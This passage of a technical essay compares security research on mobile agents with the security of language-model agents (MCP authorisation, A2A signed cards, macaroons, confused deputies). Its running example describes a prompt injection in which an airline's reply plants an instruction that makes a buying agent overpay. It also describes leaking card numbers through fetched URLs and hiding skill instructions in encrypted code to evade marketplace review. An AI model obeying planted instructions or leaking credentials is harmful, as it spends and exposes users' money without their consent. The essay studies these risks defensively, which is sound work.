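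This would in principle hide the context completely from the provider, but it is far too slow for agents. THOR, a system from 2024, took about ten minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) to run BERT-base on an encrypted text of 128 tokens. BERT-base has about 110 million weights, and an open-weight model with 70 billion is more than 600 times larger. Faster methods have appeared since, but an agent may need thousands of tokens for one task, and it produces them one after another.

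The scheme also keeps the rest of the agent on the traveller's computer. Only the traveller can decrypt the answer, so that computer has to decrypt every tool call and carry it out. Algesheimer and colleagues described the same limit, though it matters less for a program that was never going to move between hosts.

### Scrambled code with an expiry date

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same work but is hard to understand. Hohl accepted that a patient human would eventually understand the program, so he gave each agent an expiry date, which would make its data worthless by the time an attacker could read it. This works for a one-day payment token, but not for the traveller's passport number.

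By 2000 Hohl himself said it was unknown whether any obfuscation was strong enough, whether anyone could calculate a safe expiry date, or how efficient the result would be. The host could also run the code repeatedly, without reading it, to see how it reacted. *A Protocol Preventing Blackbox Tests of Mobile Agents* addresses this with registries on trusted machines, which again requires trusting a third party.

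In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no method can obfuscate every program to the "virtual black box" standard. Under that standard, an attacker can learn nothing from the obfuscated code that they couldn't learn by running the program and seeing its outputs. The proof uses two programs, C and D. C contains two secret numbers and returns the second when given the first, and 0 otherwise. D takes another program as input and returns 1 if that program returns the second secret number when given the first.

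Someone who can only send inputs to C will almost never guess the first number, so C looks like a program that always returns 0. But someone who has C's code, however scrambled, can feed it to D and get 1, so the code reveals something that the outputs do not. Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program that no method can hide.

The proof concerns specially built programs, so it does not rule out hiding a fare-comparing agent. Endsuleit and Mie thought the proof ended the search for a general obfuscating compiler but left hope for methods such as homomorphic encryption. Cryptographers have since constructed obfuscation that meets a weaker standard, which requires that if two programs of equal length always give the same answers, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. These constructions are still much too slow for ordinary software.

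Hohl's version looks weaker now than it did in 1998. It relied on code that other programs could not analyse and that humans could analyse only slowly, and language models that can read code undermine that assumption. The written parts of a language-model agent, such as its system prompt, are even harder to obfuscate because the model has to understand them to follow them. A host with a copy of the prompt can use any similar model to interpret it.

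### Keys made from the surroundings

*Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) describes an agent that carries its instructions encrypted, without the key. The agent generates the key from data it finds in its environment. Until then, even the agent's own code cannot decrypt the instructions to determine its purpose.

In their example, Alice wants to search a patent database for "smoke detector with snooze alarm" without telling the database's owner about her idea.

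1. Alice hashes the phrase to get a key and uses it to encrypt the instruction to report findings to her.
2. She combines the phrase with a random number, hashes the result, and gives the agent this second hash, the random number and the encrypted instruction.
3. The agent takes each sequence of five words in the database, combines it with the random number and hashes it.
4. If the hash matches, the agent hashes the five words alone to get the key, then decrypts the instruction and follows it.

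The database's owner can watch the whole search but learns the idea only if the database already contains it. Riordan and Schneier also made keys depend on time. A server publishes a new secret value for each period, and the agent can decrypt its instructions only when the right value appears.

The method fails when the key is easy to guess. If an agent acts on a particular fare, airline A has only a few hundred values to try and can hash them all in an instant. Riordan and Schneier also stated that an attacker with both the agent and the environment that activates it can learn everything the agent hides. Claessens and colleagues doubted that the method would be practical on a malicious host, which can feed an agent false information about its surroundings.

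For language-model agents, the method may be more useful to attackers. Riordan and Schneier described a virus whose instructions run only inside one company's network, so examining it elsewhere does not reveal them. A skill's script could hide instructions the same way. A marketplace that tests the script in its own sandbox might see only a currency converter, for example, because the encrypted part would decrypt only on the target's machine. A reviewer can still notice that the script contains encrypted data and code to decrypt and run it, and could reject skills for that reason alone.

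### Trusted hardware

Tamper-proof hardware runs the agent in a device that its host cannot open. The owner encrypts the agent for the device, which decrypts and runs it. Yee proposed using secure coprocessors. Hohl objected that nobody manufactured such devices for agent platforms because no commercial application called for them. Loureiro and colleagues added that powerful boards were too expensive to fit to everyone's machines, while smart cards had too little computing power. As a compromise, they had the host run encrypted functions, while a small trusted device checked and decrypted each result and chose the next function.

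Cloud companies now sell confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine to prevent the cloud operator from reading it. Nvidia has offered the feature on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. Before sending any data, the customer asks for an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about what software it is running. If the statement is genuine, only that software receives the customer's context.

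Confidential computing slows language models only slightly, and far less than homomorphic encryption does. A 2024 benchmark by Phala, which sells confidential computing, found an average overhead below 7% for typical language-model queries on the H100 GPU, and close to zero for the largest models and longest inputs. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the main processor and the GPU, which matters less when the GPU has more work to do.

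But the protection depends on the chips, and researchers have broken it. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.Fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value, they could work out secret keys, including one that signs Intel's attestations. A host with that key can issue false attestations. The team showed that this also undermined Nvidia's GPU protection, since a customer could receive valid-looking proof while the model ran unprotected.

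The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD do not require their products to withstand such attacks. That is a reasonable limit if the customer fears another tenant or a remote intruder, but in the old research the malicious host owned the machine. StackWarp, which researchers at the German centre CISPA published in January 2026, needed no special equipment. It let a malicious host shift the stack pointer of a protected virtual machine on AMD processors, and so change what the programs inside it did. AMD released patches.

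Confidential computing makes it much harder for a cloud employee or an intruder to read an agent's secrets, and a little harder for an operator willing to tamper with its own servers. It also makes the chip maker a trusted third party, a role that Algesheimer and colleagues argued someone had to fill.

### Secrets the model gives away

All these methods assume that the agent will keep its secret if the host cannot read it, but a language-model agent may give the secret away. Suppose airline C replies with its €400 fare and adds that it needs the customer's card number and maximum budget to hold the seat. If both are in the context, the model may send them, even if the host is honest. Confidential hardware would not prevent this, because it would protect the exchange from everyone except airline C.

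Even if a model resisted every such request, the cloud operator could still read the card number in memory. The two problems have separate causes, and a remedy for one can leave the other unsolved. The table shows this for a card number stored in different places.

| Where the card number is | Can the cloud operator read it? | Can the model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the context, on an ordinary cloud server | Yes | Yes |
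| In the context, on confidential hardware | Only by breaking the hardware | Yes |
| In the context, under homomorphic encryption | No | Yes |
| In a separate program on the same ordinary cloud server | Yes | No, if the program never passes it back |
| In a separate program on the traveller's own machine | No | No, if the program never passes it back |

Telling the model to keep a secret is a weak defence, and in the tests described earlier a check in ordinary code did better. But a check that searches outgoing text for a card number can miss one that the model has spelled out in words or encoded. The model can also leak the number without writing to the attacker directly, by fetching a web page whose address contains it. Whoever runs that website will find the number in the server's records.

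A secret can leak without an attacker, for example when the model copies a card number into a summary or memory note that the program then stores with another company. Keeping the number out of the model's context is therefore safer than trying to block every way it could leak.

### Leaving the keys at home

Claessens and colleagues describe a 1999 design by Kotzanikolaou and others in which a master agent stays at home and sends out several mobile agents. Each mobile agent visits one host, negotiates there and returns with a contract that the host has signed. None can complete a purchase. The master agent compares the contracts and presents the results to the user. A malicious host can still give false information, but the mobile agents carry no key for it to steal.

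Requiring an agent to return home before paying gave up part of what mobile agents were for, since paying on the spot mattered to a traveller with a slow or intermittent connection. Claessens and colleagues nevertheless thought that many applications needed a secure payment only at the end, and that the user might handle that step better from a normal computer. They made an exception for complex, fast-moving tasks that might require payment at any stage.

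That drawback has nearly disappeared, because a language-model agent already sends its requests through a surrounding program, and passing a payment through one more program adds little delay.

1. The model calls the payment tool with the airline's name and the amount, but no card number.
2. A separate program checks the payee and the amount, and asks the traveller to approve the payment if the rules require it.
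3. The program adds the card number and sends the payment.
4. It removes the card number from the response before the response enters the context.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 keep the number secret, but a model that airline C has persuaded can still use it to book the €400 seat. Only step 2 guards against that. In the 1999 design, the master agent had the signed contracts from all the hosts and could compare them itself. A program that only attaches credentials to whatever the model requests doesn't compare offers, so an attacker who persuades the model can use the credentials without seeing them. If the program receives the airlines' signed quotes directly, as the master agent did, it can reject the €400 seat because airline B's is cheaper.

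The program that holds an agent's credentials should run on another machine, or at least under another account, because an agent that can run arbitrary commands can often read the files and settings where programs keep their passwords. Error messages are another common leak, since the error from a failed request may include the password.

In the older work, an agent's home was a computer that the user trusted. Many people now run their agents on a vendor's cloud service, which may also store their passwords and payment details. Keeping credentials away from the model then protects them from airline C but not from the vendor, which is the host. Someone who worries about the vendor has to keep the credentials on their own device or with another company, so that no single party has both the agent and the credentials.

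Some secrets can't be kept from the model because it needs them to do its work. To choose a suitable flight, it needs to be told that the traveller uses a wheelchair, and to write to the airline about a connection, it needs the traveller's destination. It doesn't need the €500 ceiling, because ordinary code can compare the fares with the ceiling and report only which ones qualify. But if the model can submit invented fares, it can find the ceiling in about ten tries, as airline A could by re-running the old agent. The program should therefore test only fares that come from an airline's signed reply.

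## Establishing who an agent is and whose authority it carries

The program that adds the traveller's card number to a payment has to decide whose requests to carry out. Airline B faces the same decision when an unfamiliar agent asks it for a seat. Both must establish who wrote the agent, who sent it and what it may do, and none of these can be inferred from the others. For example, a thief with a stolen login can run an agent that a reputable company wrote, and an honest traveller's agent can ask to cancel somebody else's ticket. Authentication is the check on a claimed identity, and authorisation is the decision about what the identified party may do.

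### Several identities at once

Vigna's short 2004 paper *Mobile Agents* listed four identities that a mobile agent may have, while a language-model agent has at least five. Vigna's four are the agent's developer, the signer of its code, the person who dispatched it and the host it visited last. The last host matters because it had the most recent chance to change the agent. Vigna found it unclear which of the four a platform should authenticate and how its access rules should take them into account.

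| Party | In the fare errand | Nearest mobile-agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the model | Developer |
| Application developer | The firm that wrote the travel assistant and its system prompt | Developer, and often code signer |
| Deployer | The traveller's employer, which runs the assistant for its staff | Dispatcher |
| User | The traveller who wants the flight | Dispatcher |
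| Delegating agent | A conference-planning agent that passes on the request for a flight | Last host |

The last row is a loose match. Like a host, a delegating agent can distort the request it passes on, but so can anyone else whose text enters the buying agent's context.

Suppose airline B sells cheaper seats to employees of companies it has contracts with. It has to identify the employer to give the discount and the traveller to charge the right card. If thousands of copies of the assistant flood its server with searches, the airline needs to reach the application developer, who can fix the fault. Different decisions therefore depend on different identities, which partly answers Vigna's question.

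But Vigna also expected any general model to be so complex that administrators would misconfigure it. Even if an airline only marks each of the five parties as trusted or untrusted, it has 2⁵ = 32 combinations to consider. Telescript's permits avoided this by letting an agent do only what every party allowed, which takes five lists instead of 32 rules. The airline still has to decide what to allow parties it has never heard of. If it allows them nothing, it turns away most customers' agents, and if it allows them everything, the lists have little effect.

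Gary McGraw and Edward Felten illustrated the problem in 1999 in "Challenges for Secure Mobile Code," part of *Securing Java*, with an example in which Bob's applet runs on Alice's machine and communicates with Donna's applet on Charlie's. They wrote that nobody understood well how to create usable policies for such cases.

Of the five parties, the model provider may be the hardest for an outsider to identify. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* describes its purpose as letting independent, "potentially opaque" agents work together, so an airline can deal with an agent without learning which model it uses. The model can make a large difference to how the agent behaves. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which a bidder's best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth to it. One model did so in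 every trial, while another bid close to that value but matched it in only 3.3% of trials.

### What a signature on code shows

A code signature does not necessarily identify an agent's author. Jansen and Karygiannis noted that the signer may be the agent's creator, its user or someone who has reviewed it, and that the signature's meaning depends on which of them signed. In early schemes where authors signed their own code, the signature showed that the code was original, but the producer's usual disclaimers of warranty still applied.

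In Securing Java, McGraw and Felten listed three myths about code signing: that a signature shows who wrote the code, that code from an honest signer is secure, and that the signer accepts liability. Anyone can sign a program that someone else wrote, an honest signer may lack the skill to find flaws in the code, and as of 1999 no court had tested the legal weight of a signature.

Microsoft's Authenticode had these problems in practice. Internet Explorer displayed the signer's name and asked the user whether to run the program. If the user agreed, an ActiveX control (a small Windows program embedded in a web page) ran with all the user's rights, without the sandbox that Java applets had. In 1996 the programmer Fred McLain published a control called Exploder, with a valid signature that correctly named him, and it shut down the visitor's computer.

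In January 2001 the certificate authority VeriSign issued two code-signing certificates in Microsoft's name to someone who falsely claimed to work there. VeriSign revoked them, but its certificates did not include the location of its revocation list, so browsers could not check the list automatically and Microsoft had to distribute an update. McGraw and Felten had identified revocation as a weakness two years earlier.

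A signature on a skill has the same limits, and it also does not cover anything the skill refers to. If the instructions tell the agent to read the latest booking advice on a web page, the page's owner can rewrite it after the traveller has installed the skill. Programs that download more code have long had this problem, and in a skill a single sentence of instructions can create it.

Jansen and Karygiannis recommended that a trusted party review code and add its own signature. They warned that evaluations of trusted computer systems had shown how hard it was to get good reviews in time. A reviewer's signature on a skill may also lose its value when the model changes, because a new model can interpret the same instructions differently. The reviewer would have to state which models the tests covered.

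### Path histories

A developer's signature does not show where a mobile agent has been since the developer signed it. Path histories were meant to supply that information to each platform before it ran the agent. Jansen and Karygiannis describe a chain in which every platform signs an entry that covers the entry before it. In symbols, platform *P*ᵢ adds

*E*ᵢ = Sigᵢ( *P*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ₊₁, *E*ᵢ₋₁ )

where *P*ᵢ₊₁ is the platform to which it sends the agent. In the fare errand, the home platform signs an entry naming itself and airline A. A signs one naming itself and B, together with the home entry, and B signs one naming itself and C, together with A's. Airline C then checks the signatures and checks that each entry names the platform that signed the next. If C distrusts B, it can refuse the agent or give it fewer resources.

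A path history has almost the same structure as the signed chain of offers described earlier, but the traveller checks that chain at the end, while platforms can check a path history along the way to protect themselves. The platform at stop *i* has *i* signatures to check, so a trip with *n* stops needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 checks in all, or 6 for three airlines and 55 for ten.

Jansen and Karygiannis thought path histories would deter misbehaviour, since a platform could not later deny an entry it had signed. But the entries do not show what any platform did to the agent. As with the chain of offers, two cooperating platforms can remove the entries between them.

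A language-model agent that never moves has a short path history, even if it has read text from fifty websites. The useful record for such an agent is the list of sources whose text has entered its context. Fides, the Microsoft design described earlier, tracks something close to this with its trustworthiness labels, but those labels stay inside the traveller's own platform. An airline that wanted to refuse agents that had read a rival's text would have to trust the traveller's platform to report this accurately, whereas in a path history each platform signed its own entry.

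### Logging in through MCP

MCP's authorisation rules mainly concern who sent the agent. They use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the buying agent would get access to airline B's server as follows.

1. The agent's application calls the server without credentials. The server refuses, points to the authorisation server that handles its logins, and can list the permissions, called scopes, that the request needs.
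2. The application identifies itself to the authorisation server, for example with the web address of a file that describes it, and opens the traveller's browser there.
3. The traveller logs in and approves the scopes.
4. The authorisation server returns a temporary code. The application exchanges the code for an access token, using a secret it created at the start to prove that it is the application that began the process.
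5. The application attaches the token to every request, and airline B's server checks that the token was meant for it.

The check in step 5 stops a dishonest airline from reusing the traveller's token at another airline that follows the rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass on the token it received. If airline B's server needs to reach a hotel's booking service, it must get a separate token there. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a forwarded token can make the hotel's logs show the wrong source for a request, which makes investigation harder.

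Dissanayaka, writing for the foundation that oversees MCP, says in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) that the July 2026 revision turned lessons from earlier failures into firm requirements for authorisation. One requirement guards against an attacker who runs one of the authorisation servers an application uses and tries to get the application to send it a code issued by an honest server. The application must now record which server it expects an answer from and compare that with the issuer named in the response. The protection is incomplete because authorisation servers are only encouraged to name themselves. If the name is missing and the server has not announced that it will include one, the application carries on.

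A valid token shows that someone with the traveller's login approved this application for these scopes at this server. It is weaker evidence of the application's identity when the application runs on the traveller's laptop, because such an application usually receives its authorization code at a local address, and another program on the same laptop may be able to impersonate it. Anyone who steals the token can use it until it expires, which is why MCP recommends short lifetimes. A scope that permits bookings covers every seat airline B sells, including ones the traveller would never choose.

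Authorisation in MCP is optional, and these rules cover only servers that applications reach over the web. A server that runs on the traveller's own machine and exchanges text directly with the application gets its credentials from settings on that machine.

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) point out that MCP also does not require an application to verify which provider a tool belongs to before running it. Suppose the servers of airlines A and B both offer a tool named "search fares". The application uses its own rule to choose between them and may choose the wrong one. The access token would not expose the mistake, because the application would attach the correct token for whichever server it chose. Anbiaee and colleagues measured how often applications connected to several servers ran the wrong provider's tool under different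 rules for choosing between tools.

### Signed Agent Cards

In A2A, the buying agent needs to know whether an Agent Card comes from the airline it names. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which a false card matches a trusted one except for the address where agents send requests. Version 1.0 of the protocol specifies how to detect such a change.

1. The airline puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces. Without this step, two copies with the same content could have different hashes.
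2. It signs the result with its private key. The signature block names the key and can include a web address where others can find the matching public key.
3. The buying agent's application puts the card it received into the same form, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

In step 3, if the application fetches the key from whatever address the signature block gives, an attacker can sign a false card with their own key, give an address they control, and pass the check. The application therefore needs its own list of acceptable signers, or at least has to check that the address belongs to the airline. Ghumare describes a limit of the whole scheme, which is that signing protects the card's integrity but the client has to decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that an operator has to decide which algorithms to accept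 and what to do when someone revokes a key.

The specification also makes signatures optional and only recommends that clients verify them. An attacker can therefore remove a card's signature, change the address and hope that the client accepts unsigned cards. A client can guard against this by remembering which airlines normally sign their cards.

Two customers may receive different cards from the same server, both correctly signed. AG2, a framework for building agents, lets a server rewrite its card for each request and signs the new version automatically. This has legitimate uses, such as describing different services to different customers, but a reviewer who approved one signed card may not have seen the others.

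The descriptions in a card also enter the buying agent's context. If airline C writes an instruction into its own card, the card's valid signature proves only that the instruction came from C.

### Passing authority on

Suppose the conference-planning agent asks the buying agent for a flight, and the buying agent asks a third company's agent to make the booking. The airline then receives a request from an agent the traveller has never heard of. If the agents passed the traveller's original token down the chain, they would all have the same authority, and the airline could not tell them apart.

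OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, is an alternative. An agent presents the token it received, and the authorisation server issues a new one that can name both the traveller and the agent acting for them. If that agent delegates again, the next token can list the earlier agents as well. A recipient may base its decision on the traveller and the current agent, but must treat the earlier agents as information only. This is simpler than a path history, in which a platform could refuse an agent because of any previous stop, but it supplies weaker evidence because the authorisation server vouches for the whole list and the earlier agents sign nothing.

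Another approach lets each agent reduce the authority it passes on. Google researchers proposed a token that does this, the macaroon, in 2014. The issuer, here the traveller's payment service, has a secret key *K* and calculates a message authentication code over the token's identifier, *t*₀ = MAC(*K*, identifier). The planning agent receives *t*₀ and adds a limit before delegating.

*t*₁ = MAC(*t*₀, "at most €500")

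*t*₂ = MAC(*t*₁, "Lisbon to Oslo only")

The planning agent passes on the limit of €500 and *t*₁, but not *t*₀. The buying agent adds the route and passes on *t*₂. The booking agent can add further limits but cannot remove one, because it would need an earlier tag, which it cannot calculate from *t*₂. When the payment service receives the token, it recalculates the tags from *K* and checks that the payment meets every limit. Authority can only shrink along the chain, as it did when a Telescript agent shared its permit with its offspring.

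These limits work only if the service that checks them can determine whether a payment meets them. The service can compare a price with €500, but it cannot enforce "the cheapest suitable flight" without access to the other offers and the traveller's requirements.

According to Ghumare, when an A2A agent discovers midway through a task that it lacks a permission, it pauses the task and explains what it needs. A client working for another agent can pass the request up the chain. The credentials should travel by a separate channel, since every agent in the chain can read whatever passes through it. A credential that the agent obtains during one pause does not automatically cover later requests on the same task.

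How these pieces should fit together is still under discussion. In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST proposed a demonstration project based on existing standards and asked for comments on how to identify agents, delegate authority to them, record their actions and limit prompt injection. The paper set no requirements, so each service still chooses which of the parties in the table above should decide access.

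### The confused deputy

All of these checks can succeed while an agent uses its authority for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging information, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

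The compiler was genuine and its permission was valid. According to Hardy, it had authority from both the operators and the user, but no way to specify which it was using. The operators had given it permission to write statistics, but that permission also let it write to the file the user named.

The compiler could check for forbidden file names, but somebody would have to update the list whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and authorise its use. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging file. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

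MCP's documents use "confused deputy" for a narrower attack. Suppose a travel company's MCP server connects many applications to airline B, which uses a single identifier for the travel company.

1. The traveller approves the travel company's access at airline B, and B stores a cookie in the traveller's browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers an application with the travel company's server, giving the attacker's own web address for replies.
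3. The traveller clicks a link from the attacker that starts a login for this application.
4. Airline B's login system finds the cookie for the travel company and skips the approval page.
5. The travel company's server sends an authorisation code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and acts as the traveller.

The Model Context Protocol requires such a server to get the traveller's consent for each application before contacting the airline. Better identification solves the problem in this case because the attack relies on one application passing for another.

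It does not solve the problem in the fare errand, where the buying agent obeys the instruction that airline C planted in its reply and pays for the €400 seat. The application is genuine, the traveller approved it, the token is valid and C's Agent Card is correctly signed. As with the file at Tymshare, an outsider chose the target and the deputy supplied the authority.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for language-model agents. Their value in this case depends on how much each one covers. If the traveller gives the agent a capability to pay any airline up to €500, the planted line still works. If the capability covers only B's €380 seat, the agent cannot pay C. But then something that C's reply cannot influence, such as CaMeL's interpreter or the master agent that stays at home, must compare the fares before the capability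 is issued.

Tymshare's programmers could assign one authority to the line of code that wrote statistics and another to the line that wrote debugging output. A model that reads the traveller's request and C's reply together offers no such separation in its code. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines when a program is free of confused deputy attacks and relates the definition to information-flow integrity, which limits how untrusted input can influence trusted actions. The designs that place a monitor around the model enforce a version of this integrity property.

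Capabilities, like card numbers, need to stay out of the model's context. The references that Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers issue do pass through the context, so under the protocol, servers are not supposed to treat possession of a reference as proof of identity. A reference can identify a half-finished booking, for example, but it does not authorise any action.

### Authentic but misdirected

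In the paper that listed an agent's identities, Vigna warned that a malicious host could "brainwash" a mobile agent by altering its code or memory. Others would then attribute the altered agent's actions to one of its original identities, such as the person who dispatched it. He thought such tampering was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to detect or prevent.

The buying agent that obeys airline C ends up in the same position, making an unwanted payment in the traveller's name. But a malicious host needed control of the machine, whereas C only had to answer a question. A host that altered signed code would have broken the signature, and state appraisal might have caught a crude change to the memory. C changed neither the application nor the model's weights, so their signatures remain valid. Unless the agent has saved C's line in its memory, the effect can also disappear when the session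 ends, which makes it harder to reproduce.

Identification is still useful after such a purchase, because the traveller knows which company sent the line and can complain to it. The airline's authorisation server can also revoke a token, and other customers can block C. An airline with a known name has more to lose from planting instructions than the anonymous author of a web page, so an agent could reasonably be less suspicious of verified sources. It should not trust everything they send, though, because a genuine airline's server may also return customer reviews written by strangers.

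When the agent pays, credentials can show that the traveller authorised it to buy a flight for up to €500, but not that the traveller wanted this flight. To check that, someone has to compare the purchase with the original request and the other airlines' offers, or ask the traveller.

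## Securing messages and directories, from FIPA to MCP and A2A

An agent with an established identity and defined limits on what it may buy still has to find a seller and exchange messages with it. On a FIPA platform, the buying agent depends on three services for this. The Directory Facilitator (DF) lists who sells flights, the Agent Management System (AMS) keeps the authoritative list of agent names, and the communication channel carries the messages. An attacker who corrupts any of them can misdirect the purchase without tampering with the agent or its host.

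### The 1998 specification

FIPA (1998) dealt with these risks in one document, the *Agent Security Management Specification*. As Poslad and Calisti describe, the specification added an Agent Platform Security Manager, which maintained the security policies of the platform and its underlying infrastructure. The AMS authenticated agents with public and private keys. An agent selling a service could list in its DF entry the encryption it supported and certificates for its own public key and its human owner's.

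The sending agent requested protection for each message by setting fields in the envelope, and the transport carried out the request. Poslad and Calisti give a short example of a refusal. The table fills in that example with details from the fare errand, where airline B's sales agent declines to quote a fare.

| Part of the letter | Field | Value in the fare errand | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | `:destination` | The buying agent's address | Shows the channel where to deliver the letter |
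| Envelope | `:return-address` | The sales agent's address | Receives replies |
| Envelope | `:confidentiality` | `high` | Asks the transport to keep the message private |
| Envelope | `:integrity` | `high` | Asks the transport to make tampering detectable |
| Message | `refuse` | (none) | The performative |
| Message | `:sender` | Airline B's sales agent | Names the author |
| Message | `:receiver` | The buying agent | Names the reader |
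| Message | `:ontology` | Air travel | Gives the vocabulary of the content |
| Message | `:content` | The fare request, and why B declines it | Carries the substance |

The value `high` specifies a level of protection but not an algorithm, so two platforms could interpret it differently. Poslad and Calisti concluded that FIPA would need a standard ontology of security terms.

Where the two fields sit also matters. The channel takes its instructions from the envelope, so the envelope has to stay readable. Under the later transport specification, FIPA (2001), any channel handling a message may add a new copy of an envelope field that overrides the old one. If the 1998 fields had survived into that envelope, a dishonest channel could have added a second `:confidentiality` field set to `low`. A signature over the envelope would prevent this, and Vlcek and Zach (2002), in *Considerations on Secure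 FIPA Compliant Agent Architecture*, asked for an envelope whose authenticity anyone could easily check.

### What Poslad and Calisti found

When Poslad and Calisti published their analysis in 2000, FIPA had already declared the specification obsolete, and no one had reported a FIPA system that used it. FIPA's catalogue lists no successor.

They found faults in the design itself. Both the AMS and the agent stored the agent's keys, so a thief could steal them from either. The AMS relied entirely on public-key cryptography to authenticate agents, which required a hierarchy of certificate authorities and introduced new weaknesses. The specification did not define any key management for some of the encryption methods.

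FIPA's next agent management specification contained no references to security, so Poslad and Calisti examined what the remaining services accepted without verification.

The AMS registered each agent's name, but FIPA did not require it to authenticate anyone. An impostor had its best chance when an agent crashed. If airline B's sales agent went down, another agent could register under its name before it recovered and receive the buying agent's requests.

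Any agent registered with the AMS could advertise in the DF, which did not limit the number or length of descriptions. A malicious seller could use up the DF's storage with one enormous entry, or slow down everyone's searches. The DF revealed providers' details to anyone who asked, so companies could not restrict part of a directory to their trading partners. No rule required it to treat sellers of the same service fairly, so it could favour whichever had registered first. Only the agent that had registered a description could change it, but this protection depended on agent names that the AMS could not guarantee.

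The channel was a bottleneck, and a greedy or malicious user could take up all its capacity.

Poslad and Calisti also summarised the arguments for leaving security out of FIPA's standards:

- Security is so complex that only specialists can build secure systems.
- It belongs to the software in which the platform is embedded, outside the agent architecture.
- Agents do not need to discuss security settings in their own language.
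- Needs differ between applications, so no general architecture would suit them all.
- FIPA had concentrated on cooperative agents inside company networks, and some of those needed no security.

They accepted part of this, agreeing that a private network within one enterprise may already give enough protection to agents that behave rationally. They were less convinced by the third argument, because encrypting everything added a lot of overhead and some partners did not support encryption or want it. An agent that understood its own security could choose which messages to encrypt and could report breaches more accurately.

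At a minimum, they proposed, directories should authenticate agents that write to them, agents should authenticate the directories, and agents should have a private channel when they need one. For that channel they suggested the Secure Socket Layer (SSL), then the usual protection for web traffic. FIPA returned to the subject in March 2001, when it asked for proposals on agent security with a deadline of 2 April, according to UMBC AgentWeb's *Security* page.

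### Security in the agent's language

*A Security Architecture for Agent Communication Language*, by Finin, Mayfield and Thirunavukkarasu, directly contradicts the third argument. It concerns KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), an earlier agent language that also labels each message with a performative. They expected the underlying network protocols to provide much of the security, but argued that the language itself also had to express security because agents must be able to reason about it. An agent could then decide whom to deal with and by what means. It could also practise what they called lazy authentication, asking for proof of identity only when something depends on it. The buying agent, for example, could collect fare quotes from anyone who answered and authenticate only the airline it was about to pay.

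Their design adds three fields to a message. `:auth-key` shows whether the sender used its long-lasting master key or a short-lived session key. `:auth-digest` holds a hash of the message, encrypted with that key, so the receiver can check who wrote the message and whether anyone changed it. `:auth-msg-id` prevents replay. If the buying agent wanted that protection for its orders to airline B, the two would first set up a link.

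1. The buying agent sends `auth-link`, offering to prove its identity.
2. Airline B answers with `auth-challenge`, which contains a random string that only the buying agent can decrypt.
3. The buying agent returns the decrypted string, along with an encrypted identifier for its next message and, if it likes, a new session key.
4. Airline B checks the string and replies with success or an error.

Every later message carries the identifier agreed in the previous message and, in encrypted form, the identifier for the next. If the order for the €380 seat carries the identifier 7301, a thief can record the order and send it again, but airline B will reject the copy because it accepts 7301 only once. The thief cannot read the next identifier, and cannot attach a stolen one to a different order because the digest would no longer match.

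An agent too simple to do cryptography could forward a message it received to a trusted friend and ask for help checking it. The friend would need the simple agent's master key, which would also let the friend impersonate that agent.

Finin and colleagues acknowledged these limits. Both sides have to remember the next identifier. The sender also has to know the receiver in advance, so replay protection fails if the buying agent asks an intermediary to pass its request to any airline that flies to Oslo. Nothing proves that a message arrived. If several agents share one secret key, each can pose as the others.

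### Security in the platform

Vlcek and Zach started from the opposite requirement, that agents should not have to deal with security services. In their design, the platform issues certificates and session keys, and platforms that trust each other share a secret key. They used public keys mainly on open networks, because symmetric encryption, where both sides hold the same key, was at least a thousand times faster. An operator could switch security off entirely on a closed factory floor.

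But they also let an agent refuse messages that arrive without protection. To do that, the agent has to know how a message arrived, so even their design could not hide security from it completely.

In *Securing FIPA agent communication*, Borselius and Mitchell found that once the 1998 specification was gone, FIPA's messages had only one security field, `encrypted`. The field is optional and holds at most two words, one naming the encryption software and one hinting at which key to use. FIPA provided no way to check who had sent a message or whether it had changed on the way, and the leading FIPA platforms did not support the format that the field relied on.

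FIPA kept only one security field, which its transport specification describes as information for the message's final recipient. The specification defines no use of the field by the channel. Borselius and Mitchell nevertheless read the field as intended for the channel, which would put encryption under the channel's control instead of the agent's. There was therefore no agreement on who should read the field.

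One proposal was to use OpenPGP, an existing standard for encrypting and signing email. An agent could sign and encrypt a whole ACL message and put the result in an ordinary envelope, with no change to FIPA's rules. Because every agent would then have to do its own cryptography, the proposal also described two ways for the platform to do it. The agent could hand each message to a security service and get the result back, or the channel could intercept messages and process them in transit.

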